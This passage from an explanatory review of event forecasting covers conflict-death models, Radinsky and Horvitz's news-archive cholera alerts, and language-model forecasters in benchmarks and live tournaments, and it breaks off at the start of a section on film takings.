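In February 2025, before the forecast period had ended, PRIO reported that a benchmark called Conflictology was leading at both levels. It uses a place's recent monthly death counts as the range of possibilities for the coming months. The model in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), by Randahl and Vegelius, was close behind at country level. The models by Mittermaier and colleagues were next for the smaller squares.

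Those models had narrowly beaten benchmarks based on conflict history in retrospective tests on 2018 to 2023. Their failure to lead in the live test doesn't prove the earlier result wrong, because scores vary a lot from year to year. Country-level scores also depend heavily on a few wars. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 57,166 deaths in Ukraine from August 2024 to July 2025, more than three times as many as in the next country.

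How models rank also depends on how they are scored. More than 99% of the squares have no deaths in an average month, so a model can score well overall by predicting zero almost everywhere. When Mittermaier and colleagues compared models only in countries and years with some violence, their model clearly did better than the benchmarks. In countries without violence the benchmarks ranked higher, because a model that allows for a small chance of an outbreak scores slightly worse whenever none occurs.

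PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the challenge closed in 2025 with a public leaderboard. As with the FluSight hub, its rankings compare whole models, so they can't isolate the value of news. Mittermaier and colleagues, for example, used data on history, geography, population and climate, but no news text. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) has the same limitation. Its model uses only the pattern of past violence in space and time, yet it beat the 2020 version of VIEWS, which had many more inputs, on the main measure for all three types of violence. This suggests that forecasters had not used all the information in past violence, so a news signal may look more valuable than it is when tested against a simple summary of that history.

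*From Newswire to Nexus* proposes forecasting from news agency reports without waiting for people to turn them into event records. The most plausible gain is speed, since the reports are available weeks before the event records. A fair test of this would use only the conflict records available on each forecast date.

VIEWS's forecasts for 2026, published by the humanitarian news service ReliefWeb, show how difficult it is to forecast deaths even in wars already under way. VIEWS forecast 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, less than half the 59,600 that UCDP had recorded so far in 2025, partly because the model allowed for the war ending. For Sudan it forecast 4,300, against about 7,200 recorded. The Sudan forecast had more than doubled in a month as the fighting worsened.

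## Learning from a news archive which events follow which

Monthly event counts show how much is happening in a country, but not which event led to which. In a 2013 paper, Radinsky and Horvitz used the order of New York Times articles from 1986 to 2007 to estimate how likely one reported event is to follow another, such as cholera after a flood.

### From stated causes to storylines

The method grew out of an earlier program, Pundit. For that program, Radinsky and colleagues collected headlines that stated a cause, such as "X because Y". Pundit could apply an old example to a new place. If an earthquake in Turkey had led the Red Cross to send help to Ankara, the program could predict help for Port-au-Prince after an earthquake in Haiti, because both cities are capitals. After a report of cocaine at the Kennedy Space Center, it predicted that a few people would be arrested. Human judges found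 Pundit's predictions about as good as those of non-experts.

Many such predictions are obvious. In Gradient Flow's *Forecasting events, from disease outbreaks to sales to cancer research*, Radinsky recalls that after the killing of an Iranian professor, an early version of the system predicted a funeral. Headlines that state a cause contain only links people already know. Radinsky and Horvitz therefore counted which events came later in the same continuing story, whether or not a journalist had connected them.

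### How the system turns articles into alerts

The system works in five steps:

1. Group articles into *storylines*, which are series of articles about one continuing story.
2. Add background facts about each place, such as its population density, its GDP and how much of its area is water.
3. Where examples are scarce, generalise, for instance from "Rwanda" to "African country".
4. Count how often the target event came later in a storyline after a given clue, and divide by how often the clue appeared.
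5. Combine the clues in a new article into one probability, and issue an alert if the event is more likely than not.

To build storylines, the software finds the 50 articles closest in wording to each article, normally within 14 days of it, then leaves out any that would add too many new people, places and organisations. The researchers tested this on articles that people had already sorted into stories. Leaving out these articles raised the share of articles that belonged in their storyline from 34% to 70%, but lowered the share of relevant articles that the software found from 80% to 63%. The roughly 30% of articles still in the wrong storyline could create false sequences.

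The system has to generalise because even a large archive contains few examples of any one event. "Rwanda cholera outbreak" appeared only 33 times, and the African country of Comoros never appeared. When the system generalises the first event, it may have to change the target too. A disaster somewhere in Africa is little help in predicting deaths in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, so the system instead counts deaths in the capital of whichever country had the disaster. It keeps the general version only if that makes predictions on the training data more precise.

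Anyone rebuilding the method would need to correct the formula the paper prints for combining clues, which multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the base rate of cholera is 1%, and each of two unrelated clues raises the chance to 10%. The printed formula compares 0.1 × 0.1 with 0.9 × 0.9, which gives a chance of about 1%, the same as with no clues. The correct calculation starts with the base-rate odds of 1:99 and multiplies them by 11 for each clue, which gives 121:99, or a chance of 55%.

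The alert rule also needs changing for cholera. A 50% threshold makes sense only if a false alarm and a missed outbreak are equally harmful. But according to the paper, cholera kills more than half of those who go untreated and fewer than 1% of those who get prompt rehydration, so a missed outbreak is probably much worse than a false alarm.

### The chance of cholera after a flood

The paper gives these examples of the probabilities the system learned:

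| First report | Later report | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | Flood | 18% |
| Flood anywhere | Cholera | 1% |
| Flood in a country with more than 5% water cover | Cholera in that country | 14% |
| The same, with a population density above 100 | Cholera in that country | 16% |
| Flood in Lima | Cholera in Lima | 33% |
| Flood in Rwanda | Cholera in Rwanda | 67% |

A forecaster who knows only that a flood has occurred would put the chance of cholera at 1%. The chance rises to 14% if the country has more than 5% water cover, and knowing that it is also densely populated adds little. If the country is Rwanda, the chance is 67%, the only cholera figure in the table high enough to trigger an alert by itself.

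The paper doesn't report how many floods any of these figures come from. The Rwandan figure could come from three floods, two of them followed by cholera, and Lima's from three floods, one of them followed by cholera. For two out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance is about 9% to 99%. Even for 20 out of 30, it would be about 47% to 83%. The number of floods can't be inferred from the 33 mentions of cholera in Rwanda, since several articles may describe the same outbreak.

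The 14% figure is probably more reliable than Rwanda's 67% because it draws on more countries. But it is consistent with the 1% for all floods only if countries with more than 5% water cover account for at most about one in nine flood reports. There is very little data for the longer pattern of drought, then storms, then cholera, which Radinsky told Gradient Flow was based on "around six examples from Angola". She also said the pattern occurs in countries with little water, which does not fit well with the 5% rule.

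Disaster records provide an independent check. Rieckmann, Tamason and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Droughts and Floods and Their Association with Cholera Outbreaks*, compared severe droughts and floods with cholera outbreaks in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2010. Cholera outbreaks began during 34 of 515 floods (7%) and 35 of 118 droughts (30%). The percentage is higher for droughts because they last much longer. For the same number of people over the same length of time, outbreaks were 144 times as frequent during floods, and 4.3 times as frequent during droughts, as in periods with neither disaster.

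These results support the idea that droughts and floods can both be warning signs of cholera. But 217 of the 276 outbreaks began during neither, so an alert for every severe drought and flood would have caught only 21% of them.

The most widely repeated figure is from Radinsky and Horvitz, who report that cholera appeared later in the storyline after 16 (84%) of Bangladesh's 19 significant droughts between 1960 and 1991. Later accounts turn this into a percentage of cholera outbreaks. In the Gradient Flow interview, a drought came before 84% of cholera outbreaks, and in American Technion Society's *High-Tech Future* (2020), droughts followed by storms occurred in 84% of cholera cases. Only the original figure can be used to estimate how often cholera follows a drought.

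Even the original figure means little without a comparison, because cholera is common in Bangladesh. The paper cites a study that found about 50,000 cases in ordinary years in the late 1980s. Someone who picked a random date and waited long enough would also find a report of cholera.

### Results against two baselines

For the main test, the researchers gave the system the first article of each storyline from 1998 to 2007 and checked whether it predicted the death, disease outbreak or riot that a later article reported. A broader test covered every kind of headline from 2006 and 2007. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

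| Target | Full system | Frequency baseline | Co-occurrence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 83% / 81% | 59% / under 1% | 46% / 61% |
| Disease outbreaks | 61% / 33% | 13% / 3% | 40% / under 1% |
| Riots | 91% / 51% | 50% / 1% | 61% / 14% |
| All events | 24% / 100% | under 1% / 100% | 7% / 100% |

The frequency baseline uses only how often an event appeared in the training articles. The co-occurrence baseline uses how often two events appear in the same texts, whichever came first. The paper presents the co-occurrence baseline as an estimate of how well people would do, but no people made forecasts for the comparison.

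The full system beat both, but the frequency baseline was very weak. Rare events almost never have a base rate above 50%, so a baseline with that threshold hardly ever issues an alert. A fairer test would lower each baseline's threshold until it caught as many events as the full system, then compare precision. It would also include a rule based on each place's recent history, since such a rule was hard to beat in the conflict forecasts.

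Both baselines also had 100% recall for all events, so the system's 100% recall is not evidence of skill. At 24% precision, about three predictions were wrong for every one that was right.

The paper's introduction gives a precision of 70% to 90% for deaths, disease outbreaks and riots, and MIT Technology Review's *Software Predicts Tomorrow’s News by Analyzing Today’s and Yesterday’s* (2013) repeats this range. The precision for disease outbreaks in the test was 61%, which is below that range. For every 100 outbreaks, the system predicted 33 and raised about 21 false alarms.

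The researchers also measured how much the added knowledge helped. The cells again give precision, then recall.

| Target | News text only | With background facts | With generalisation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 80% / 59% | 81% / 62% | 81% / 67% | 83% / 81% |
| Disease outbreaks | 44% / 34% | 52% / 31% | 53% / 28% | 61% / 33% |
| Riots | 88% / 38% | 87% / 42% | 88% / 42% | 91% / 51% |
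| All events | 19% / 100% | 19% / 100% | 21% / 100% | 24% / 100% |

For disease, the two additions together raised precision by 17 points and left recall almost unchanged. For deaths and riots, they mainly helped the system find more events. This comparison is the paper's most convincing because it tests the same system with and without each addition. However, the paper doesn't report how many disease or riot storylines it used, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

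In a separate test, the system predicted whether an event would kill fewer than ten people, tens of people or hundreds. It chose the right group 81% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing the lowest group. It was less reliable for events that killed hundreds, recognising about 56% of them.

### How the researchers chose the test storylines

Radinsky and Horvitz selected storylines that contained a word for the target event, such as "killed" or "cholera", and checked by hand that the event had occurred. To avoid trivial predictions, they required that the first article contain no such word. But they still chose each storyline because the event appeared later in it, which a forecaster could not have known. A live system would have to process every flood report, including the many that are not followed by the target event.

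The paper doesn't explain how many storylines without an outbreak it included, or where the false alarms in its precision figures came from. This matters because precision depends on the share of storylines that lead to an outbreak. If half the disease storylines in the test did, a precision of 61% and a recall of 33% would mean false alarms in about 21% of the others. If only 1% of storylines led to an outbreak in real use, the same system would raise about 63 false alarms for every correct alert.

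The background facts may also have given the system information from the future. The system took them from Wikipedia and other online sources, and the paper doesn't mention using versions from before each forecast date. Later figures would matter little for a country's water cover, which hardly changes, but more for its GDP and population. Wikipedia's categories and descriptions may also reflect the disasters the system was trying to predict. A test could avoid this problem by using copies of each source saved before the test period.

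### Lead times and the difference between reports and events

The system predicted newspaper reports, which can appear long after an event or not at all. If the New York Times didn't cover an outbreak, the test counted it as no outbreak. Disasters also attract reporters, so cholera after a famous flood is more likely to be reported than cholera in an ordinary month. Rieckmann and colleagues warn of a similar bias in their data, because aid organisations arrive after a disaster with the means to test for cholera.

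The difference is clearest for deaths. When the first article reports an earthquake, many of the victims may already be dead, and the system only has to predict that a later article will report their deaths. Such a prediction can help estimate the scale of a disaster, but it is closer to a nowcast than a forecast.

The riot results also include peaceful protests. One of the paper's examples begins with the acquittal of four New York police officers who had shot dead Amadou Diallo, an unarmed man. The system issued a riot alert based on an article from 26 February 2000, and the event counted as the riot was a protest reported the next day under the headline "Marchers Protest Diallo Verdict". Another article from the 26th already described people shouting at police, so the alert probably gave no warning of the first protests.

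The paper gives the time from alert to target event in days:

| Target | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 8 | 41 |
| Disease outbreaks | 12 | 273 |
| Riots | 18 | 30 |
| All events | 9 | 21 |

For disease, half the successful alerts came no more than 12 days before the outbreak, so a few very long gaps must have raised the mean to 273 days. If three-quarters of the gaps were 12 days, for example, the rest would have to average almost three years. With gaps that long, an outbreak may have nothing to do with the first event. The researchers also left predicting exact dates to future work, so the alerts had no expiry date and each had a good chance of eventually coming true.

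### The Angola alerts

Angola is the paper's main example of a cholera forecast. On 17 February 2006 the New York Times reported a severe drought in Africa, and the system issued a cholera alert. It issued another after a report on 26 January 2007 about a deadly storm in Angola. Four days later, the newspaper reported that cholera cases had risen sharply after floods. The system appears to have warned of the outbreak almost a year ahead and again just before it.

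The epidemic had begun before either alert. WHO's *Cholera Country Profile* (2007) dates its start to 13 February 2006, four days before the drought article. The epidemic peaked that April, with 950 new cases a day. Cases had been rising again since the rainy season began in mid-October, according to de Queiroz (2007) in *HEALTH-ANGOLA*. Agence France-Presse's report on the January floods, *Angolans Face Killer Floods As Death Toll Tops 80*, also mentions that cholera had already killed more than 2,000 people.

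The second alert may have correctly anticipated a surge, but anyone who knew that floods spread cholera and that Angola already had it would have expected one too. MIT Technology Review misleadingly describes cholera as having "become established" less than a week after the storm reports. A warning before 13 February 2006 would have been much more valuable, because Angola had reported no cholera cases since 1996.

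The drought article is also a doubtful clue, because it described the worst drought in decades in eastern Africa, and Angola is in the south-west of the continent. Elsewhere, the paper gives an almost identical storyline for Rwanda, with the same dates for the drought, the storm and the cholera outbreak.

The paper's other detailed cholera alert followed a cyclone in Bangladesh in 1991, before the 1998–2007 test period. The researchers say the system would have issued it four days before the outbreak. But they date the outbreak by an article reporting that an epidemic "threatened" eight million people, so others had already recognised the danger.

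### Cuba and later use

The best-known claim of a live forecast concerns Cuba's cholera outbreak in 2012. According to an award citation reproduced in Technion's *MIT top 35 Innovator*, Radinsky's software "had predicted it months earlier". The American Technion Society says the system picked up an article about a Cuban drought in April 2011 and detected tropical storms "a year and a half later". Radinsky then alerted relief organisations, it says, and cholera broke out soon afterwards.

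Those dates don't fit, because a year and a half after April 2011 is October 2012, and ECDC's *Epidemiological update* reports that Cuba confirmed the outbreak on 3 July 2012. Radinsky may have been speaking loosely, and ECDC does mention heavy rain in the preceding weeks. Neither account gives the date or wording of the alert, or the number of similar alerts that were false alarms. Cholera had also been spreading in nearby Haiti since 2010, which made an outbreak in Cuba more likely with or without a drought.

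In February 2013, Horvitz told MIT Technology Review that the researchers had contacted potential users such as aid agencies. The magazine reported that Microsoft had no plans for a product. That October, NoCamels (2013) reported that Radinsky was working with medical organisations to put the cholera forecasts into use, but gave no results. No published live trial appears to have followed.

Cholera forecasting did reach live use, but with satellite data instead of a news archive. Satellites also cover places that no reporter visits. The University of Washington's *From the first computer at UW to satellite predictions of cholera* describes a model that uses satellite data partly because outbreaks in places like Bangladesh follow peaks in plankton. Its developers first tested it on a past outbreak in Yemen. *Model to Forecast Cholera Outbreaks* (Carroll, 2019) reports that a British-led aid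 effort began using it there in 2018.

### What a live trial would need

A live trial of the news method would have to include every qualifying drought and flood, whether or not cholera followed. The researchers would need to do the following:

- Fix the list of countries, the definition of an outbreak and the alert threshold in advance.
- Publish each alert on the day it is issued, with a place, a probability and an expiry date.
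- Take outcomes from health authorities instead of the newspapers that supply the signal.
- Compare the alerts with simple rules based on the season, recent cholera cases and floods alone.
- Score new outbreaks separately from surges in existing ones.

The trial would also have to be long. In the 21 years of records that Rieckmann and colleagues used, 59 outbreaks across sub-Saharan Africa began during a severe drought or flood, just under three a year. At that rate, a five-year trial there would cover only about 14.

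Researchers have recently paid more attention to separating new developments from repeated ones. Karumuri, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Forecasting Capabilities of Narrative Networks on Emerging Stories*, studied news about Canada's 2022 Freedom Convoy, Hurricane Melissa in 2025 and the 2025–26 Iranian protests. They used a language model to turn each article into a network of people, things and actions. "The police cleared protesters", for example, links "police" to "clear" and "clear" to "protester". They predicted which new links would appear the next day between items already in the network. They scored new links separately because most links in such a test are repeats, so a method can do well by predicting only repeats.

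The best simple rule multiplied the number of links leading out of one item by the number leading into the other. Its area under the curve was 0.76 to 0.79, which was 11.3 to 14.5 percentage points better than a baseline that stores past links. Most of this advantage came from the items already mentioned most often in the news. The rule therefore mainly predicts that prominent names will keep acquiring new links, which is much easier than predicting that a drought may lead to cholera.

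## Forecasting with language models that read the news

Radinsky and Horvitz's system could issue alerts only for kinds of events it had counted in old news. A large language model doesn't need these counts, because it has learned from huge amounts of text. A user can give it a dated question and some recent articles and get back a probability. In 2022 Zou and colleagues tested this idea with Autocast, a collection of past forecasting questions. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news and combined several forecasts, as most later systems do. By late 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as professional forecasters in live tournaments. It is less clear how much the news improves their forecasts, or how well they forecast outbreaks and unrest.

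### From a question to a probability

Most systems follow the same procedure:

1. Write a question with a deadline and an exact rule for deciding the answer.
2. Retrieve articles published before the forecast date.
3. Have the model weigh them and state a probability.
4. Repeat this several times and combine the answers.
5. Correct the result for any bias in earlier forecasts.
6. Score it when the answer is known.

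For the third step, the forecasting platform Metaculus gives its own bots a news summary and a fixed set of instructions. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model research the question separately, and each chooses its next search after reading the results of the last. When the researchers asked another model to read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a simple average. They then had it identify points of disagreement and search for facts to settle them, which worked better.

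Language models also tend to be too cautious, so an event with a true chance of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. A common correction, *Platt scaling*, multiplies the logit of the forecast by a number fitted to past results and adds a constant. If the multiplier is 1.5 and the constant is zero, a forecast of 85% becomes 93% and one of 45% becomes 43%.

### Scoring a protest forecast

In an invented example, a language model is asked on 1 June, "Will at least 10,000 people protest against the fuel tax in the capital between 8 and 14 June, according to a national newspaper?" Protests of that size took place in 5 of the last 50 weeks, so the base rate is 10%. A news search finds that unions have called a march for 10 June, that their last march drew 6,000 people, and that the government has offered talks.

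Five runs of the model give 30%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 85%. The median is 45%, but the one high answer raises the mean to 50%. A careful operator would check whether the 85% run found something the others missed, such as a second union joining the march.

The *Brier score* is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. EMBERS's probability score was one minus the Brier score.

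| Forecast | Score if the protest happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 45% | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |
| Base rate, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Coin toss, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One result can't show which forecast was better. But if such protests happen 45% of the time when the news looks like this, the model's score will average about 0.25 over many questions, compared with 0.37 for the base rate.

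The Brier score gives little credit for skill at predicting rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, in which half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half have a base rate of 5%. Always giving the base rate scores about 0.15. Predicting every rare event perfectly would improve the average only to about 0.125. A modest improvement on the 50% questions, from 0.25 to 0.15, would improve it to about 0.10. A system could therefore rank near the top of a mixed test without being able to forecast outbreaks at all. Anyone choosing a system for outbreaks should score those questions separately and compare the result with the score from always giving the base rate.

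### How tests on past questions mislead

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often test models on questions whose answers are already known, but those answers may have been in the model's training data. Developers publish cutoff dates for their models' knowledge, but these dates are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 could give the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November if the user first told it that its cutoff was in November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. It is safer to use only questions that resolved after the model's release.

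Search results can also reveal the answer. Publishers edit pages without changing the date, and old articles gain new sidebars and comments. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting the results to January to September 2024, and got a page dated 14 January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results can leak information even when the pages are unedited. A search for "Wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside China had heard of before Covid. Saving articles on the day they appear solves the problem of later edits, and a simple word-matching search avoids the ranking problem, though it may find less relevant articles.

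The choice of questions can also leak information. If a researcher in 2025 uses only resolved questions, a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could be included only if the answer was "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' set resolved early in this way. Questions that a program writes from later news can instead be so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand. One set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Even a simple classifier could answer over 80% of that set's yes-or-no questions correctly.

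Small leaks matter because the differences between forecasters are small. On past questions, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the researchers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If leaks had given away the answers to 2.7% of the questions, that alone could explain the difference in scores. On the researchers' harder set of 1,610 questions from betting markets, the system did slightly worse than the market.

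A model can have an unfair advantage even if its training data contains none of the outcomes. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, points out that a model trained closer to the test dates has learned more of the recent news and can search more precisely. Comparing an older and a newer model on the same past questions therefore partly measures when their training ended.

### Removing and restoring the news

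The direct way to measure what the news adds to a forecast is to run the same model with and without it. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) did this in *TimeSeek* with ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 150 questions from the betting market Kalshi. Each model forecast every question at five points between the market's opening and its close, without seeing the price.

Search improved every model's overall score. The table shows the average change in skill score across the ten models, calculated from the paper's figures with the market price as the baseline.

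| Time of forecast | Average change from adding search | Models that beat the market with search |
|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +6 | 4 of 10 |
| 25% of the way through | +20 | 1 of 10 |
| Halfway | +23 | None |
| 75% of the way through | +34 | None |
| Just before closing | +118 | None |

Search helped most just before closing, when the news may already have made the outcome nearly certain, which is closer to nowcasting than forecasting. The table exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because the skill score divides by the market's error, which is usually smallest at the end. Still, search added little soon after opening, when a forecast is most useful, and it made three of the ten models worse.

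The benefit of search also depended on the subject. Search raised the average skill score by 96 points for economic questions and 39 for sport, but lowered it by 8 for politics, where seven of the ten models did worse. On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search but was 48 points behind with search. Lee and colleagues used only 30 questions per subject and reported no confidence intervals, so the political result may be partly luck. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more news will improve a forecast of unrest.

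*RAP* (2026) also finds that its agents, which are models that carry out their own searches, gained less from search when forecasting research trends than when judging the current state of research.

More searching isn't always better either. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compares two ways of using GPT-5.4 to forecast 37 events. In one, the model identifies the quantities it needs and then searches for them. In the other, it searches freely before building its estimate. The first method averaged 11.7 searches and scored 0.0802, while the second averaged 23.9 and scored 0.0882. The test is too small to establish a difference in accuracy, but the first method used about half as many searches.

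### Training on questions made from old news

Most systems use a general-purpose model without further training. Some researchers train a model for forecasting, but this takes far more questions than people have written, so they use a program to turn each archived news article into a question that readers could not have answered the day before the article appeared. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a set of 52,183 such questions, made from five news outlets' articles, with answers dated August 2025 to February 2026. The researchers chose the best version of their model using 1,000 questions from March 2026, made from four other outlets' articles. The later dates make it less likely that a model will do well only because its training data included the outcomes.

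In training, the model answers each question several times, and the software makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Suppose it answers 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. The Brier scores are 0.49, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01. The last two are better than the average of 0.21, so training reinforces those answers and discourages the first two. If the event doesn't happen, training does the opposite. Over thousands of questions, the model scores best by stating a probability that matches how often such events occur.

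Many training systems give the model a fixed set of articles for each question. *AlphaBet*, for example, keeps only the most relevant passage from each article. This teaches the model to weigh evidence but not to find it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let a small model run its own searches while training on more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it made 2.25 search attempts per question instead of 3.8.

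On 265 questions, the small trained model effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5 using the same tools, scoring 0.254 to Opus's 0.256 on a variant of the Brier score, but it cost about 5% as much to run. Training seems to have made it use retrieved news more efficiently, which matters to anyone who needs forecasts for hundreds of districts every week.

Training can also leak answers. If one question reveals who won an election, later training questions about the new government's policies become easier. Putting the questions in date order helps, but Paleka and colleagues note that the model is then trained only on short-range forecasts, because it has always learned what happened just before.

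### Live tournaments

Live tournaments avoid most of these problems because nobody knows the answers yet. Metaculus runs one in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes against the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means the two teams did equally well. The figures come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

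| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. Combining more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

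In the spring tournament, Metaculus also ran 65 bots of its own with identical instructions, most of which combined one model with a news summary. The best of these simple bots used GPT-5.1, but for the first time none reached the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several news and web searches at once and combined repeated forecasts. This suggests that how a bot does its research now matters as well as which model it uses, although the tournament didn't test the parts of any system separately.

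ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares language models with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. However, the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned to test them again in autumn 2026.

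Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that round worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, which isn't how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also points out that some models may copy the market. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

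*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this by comparing ForecastBench's entrants with those prices. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore doesn't show that a system adds information to the market price.

Language models are nevertheless clearly gaining on human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies. In November, Alexander judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialised systems equalled or beat the best people on standard questions, and that general models were about six months behind.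 It is still unclear how well these systems answer conditional questions. Officials deciding on a fuel tax, for example, would need to know how much it would raise the risk of riots.

### Adding a model to an existing forecast

A model that is less accurate than the market can still improve on it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combine the two with the formula

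combined forecast = market + *λ* × (model − market).

If the market says 70%, the model says 55% and *λ* is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. To find the best *λ*, let *d* be the model's forecast minus the market's, and *e* the market's forecast minus the outcome. The combined forecast's average Brier score is then the average of (*e* + *λd*)², which is lowest when

*λ* = −(average of *d* × *e*) / (average of *d*²).

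For example, if the average of *d* × *e* is −0.008 and the average of *d*² is 0.04, the best *λ* is 0.2. The model's Brier score is then 0.024 worse than the market's, but the combination's is 0.0016 better. The combination improves on the market because the model tends to be lower than the market when the market is too high, and higher when the market is too low.

The researchers tested four older models, without any news, on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the two sets of forecasts improved the score by 3.35%. This gain is small, but it was larger where few people had traded or made predictions, and many local outbreaks and protests have no market or only a thin one. The gain roughly halved when the researchers gave the models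 the existing forecast first, so it is better to get the model's answer before showing it the market price.

### Outbreaks, unrest and films

General tournaments contain few questions about outbreaks or protests, and studies of these subjects are much weaker than the tournaments. For outbreaks, researchers mostly use language models to supply an input to a numerical model. *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025) does this for hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. The language model reads a few relevant passages and rates the likely effect on transmission within fixed limits. It also gives its confidence and a short reason. The numerical model then uses the rating. The limits prevent one misread article from changing the forecast too much, and a health official can check the reason.

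*EpiGuard* (2026) likewise combines a language model's assessment of evidence with several numerical models. In a case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, it used 12 weeks of case counts to forecast the next four weeks, and detected the outbreak earlier than the comparison methods. One outbreak isn't enough to estimate how often the system would raise a false alarm. PandemicLLM, described in *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), turns case counts, policies and genetic data into text, and predicts a category of hospitalisation trend instead of a number.

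*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's forecasts of monthly conflict deaths in five countries, with and without recent information. With the information, the average error fell from 176 deaths to 97 for Iran but rose from 326 to 363 for Somalia. The reported error for Israel fell from 218 to 94, but all of GPT-4's results for Israel with the information are identical to those of another model, Llama-2, without it, which suggests a copying mistake. The information included weekly death counts as well as a news summary, so the improvement for Iran may not have come from the news.

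*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* tests whether models can predict that conflict deaths in a country will rise at least 30% above their recent level. It uses 660 cases from 22 countries and measures accuracy by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Always predict a rise | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o, with recent event counts | 0.168 |
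| Llama-3.3-70B, country and dates only | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with recent event counts | 0.252 |
| Regression on recent violence | 0.402 |

Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the countries with the least press coverage for their level of conflict. GPT-4o never predicted one in the countries with the most coverage, so it missed all five that occurred there. The models' predictions evidently depended on the country rather than the month. But the comparison favours the regression, which was fitted to 968 earlier cases and used recent deaths, while the language models received no articles and at most event counts. They were also much older than the models in the 2026 tournaments. The results are a good reason to include a simple regression as a baseline, but they don't show that current models can't forecast conflict from news.

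*MIRAI* (2024) tests GPT-4o agents on forecasting events recorded in GDELT. The duplicates and errors in GDELT's records therefore affect its scores too.

The nearest test for films is *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (2025). Models ranked titles by expected popularity from their descriptions, and did worse than the baseline when given only the genre. Fuller descriptions helped the larger versions of Llama 3.1, but the smallest version did worse again when the descriptions became too complex. The test used neither news nor box-office takings.

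## Forecasting film takings from blogs, tweets and searches

A forecast of a film's opening weekend is easy to check but hard to improve. By the week before release, the distributor already knows the film's budget, marketing plans, cinema count and survey results. Several of the best-known studies of tweets, searches and page views didn't test whether such data adds anything to a forecast based on those facts.

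### Forecasts without online signals

The simplest predictor is the number of cinemas showing a film, which reflects the studio's expectations and limits how many tickets the film can sell.

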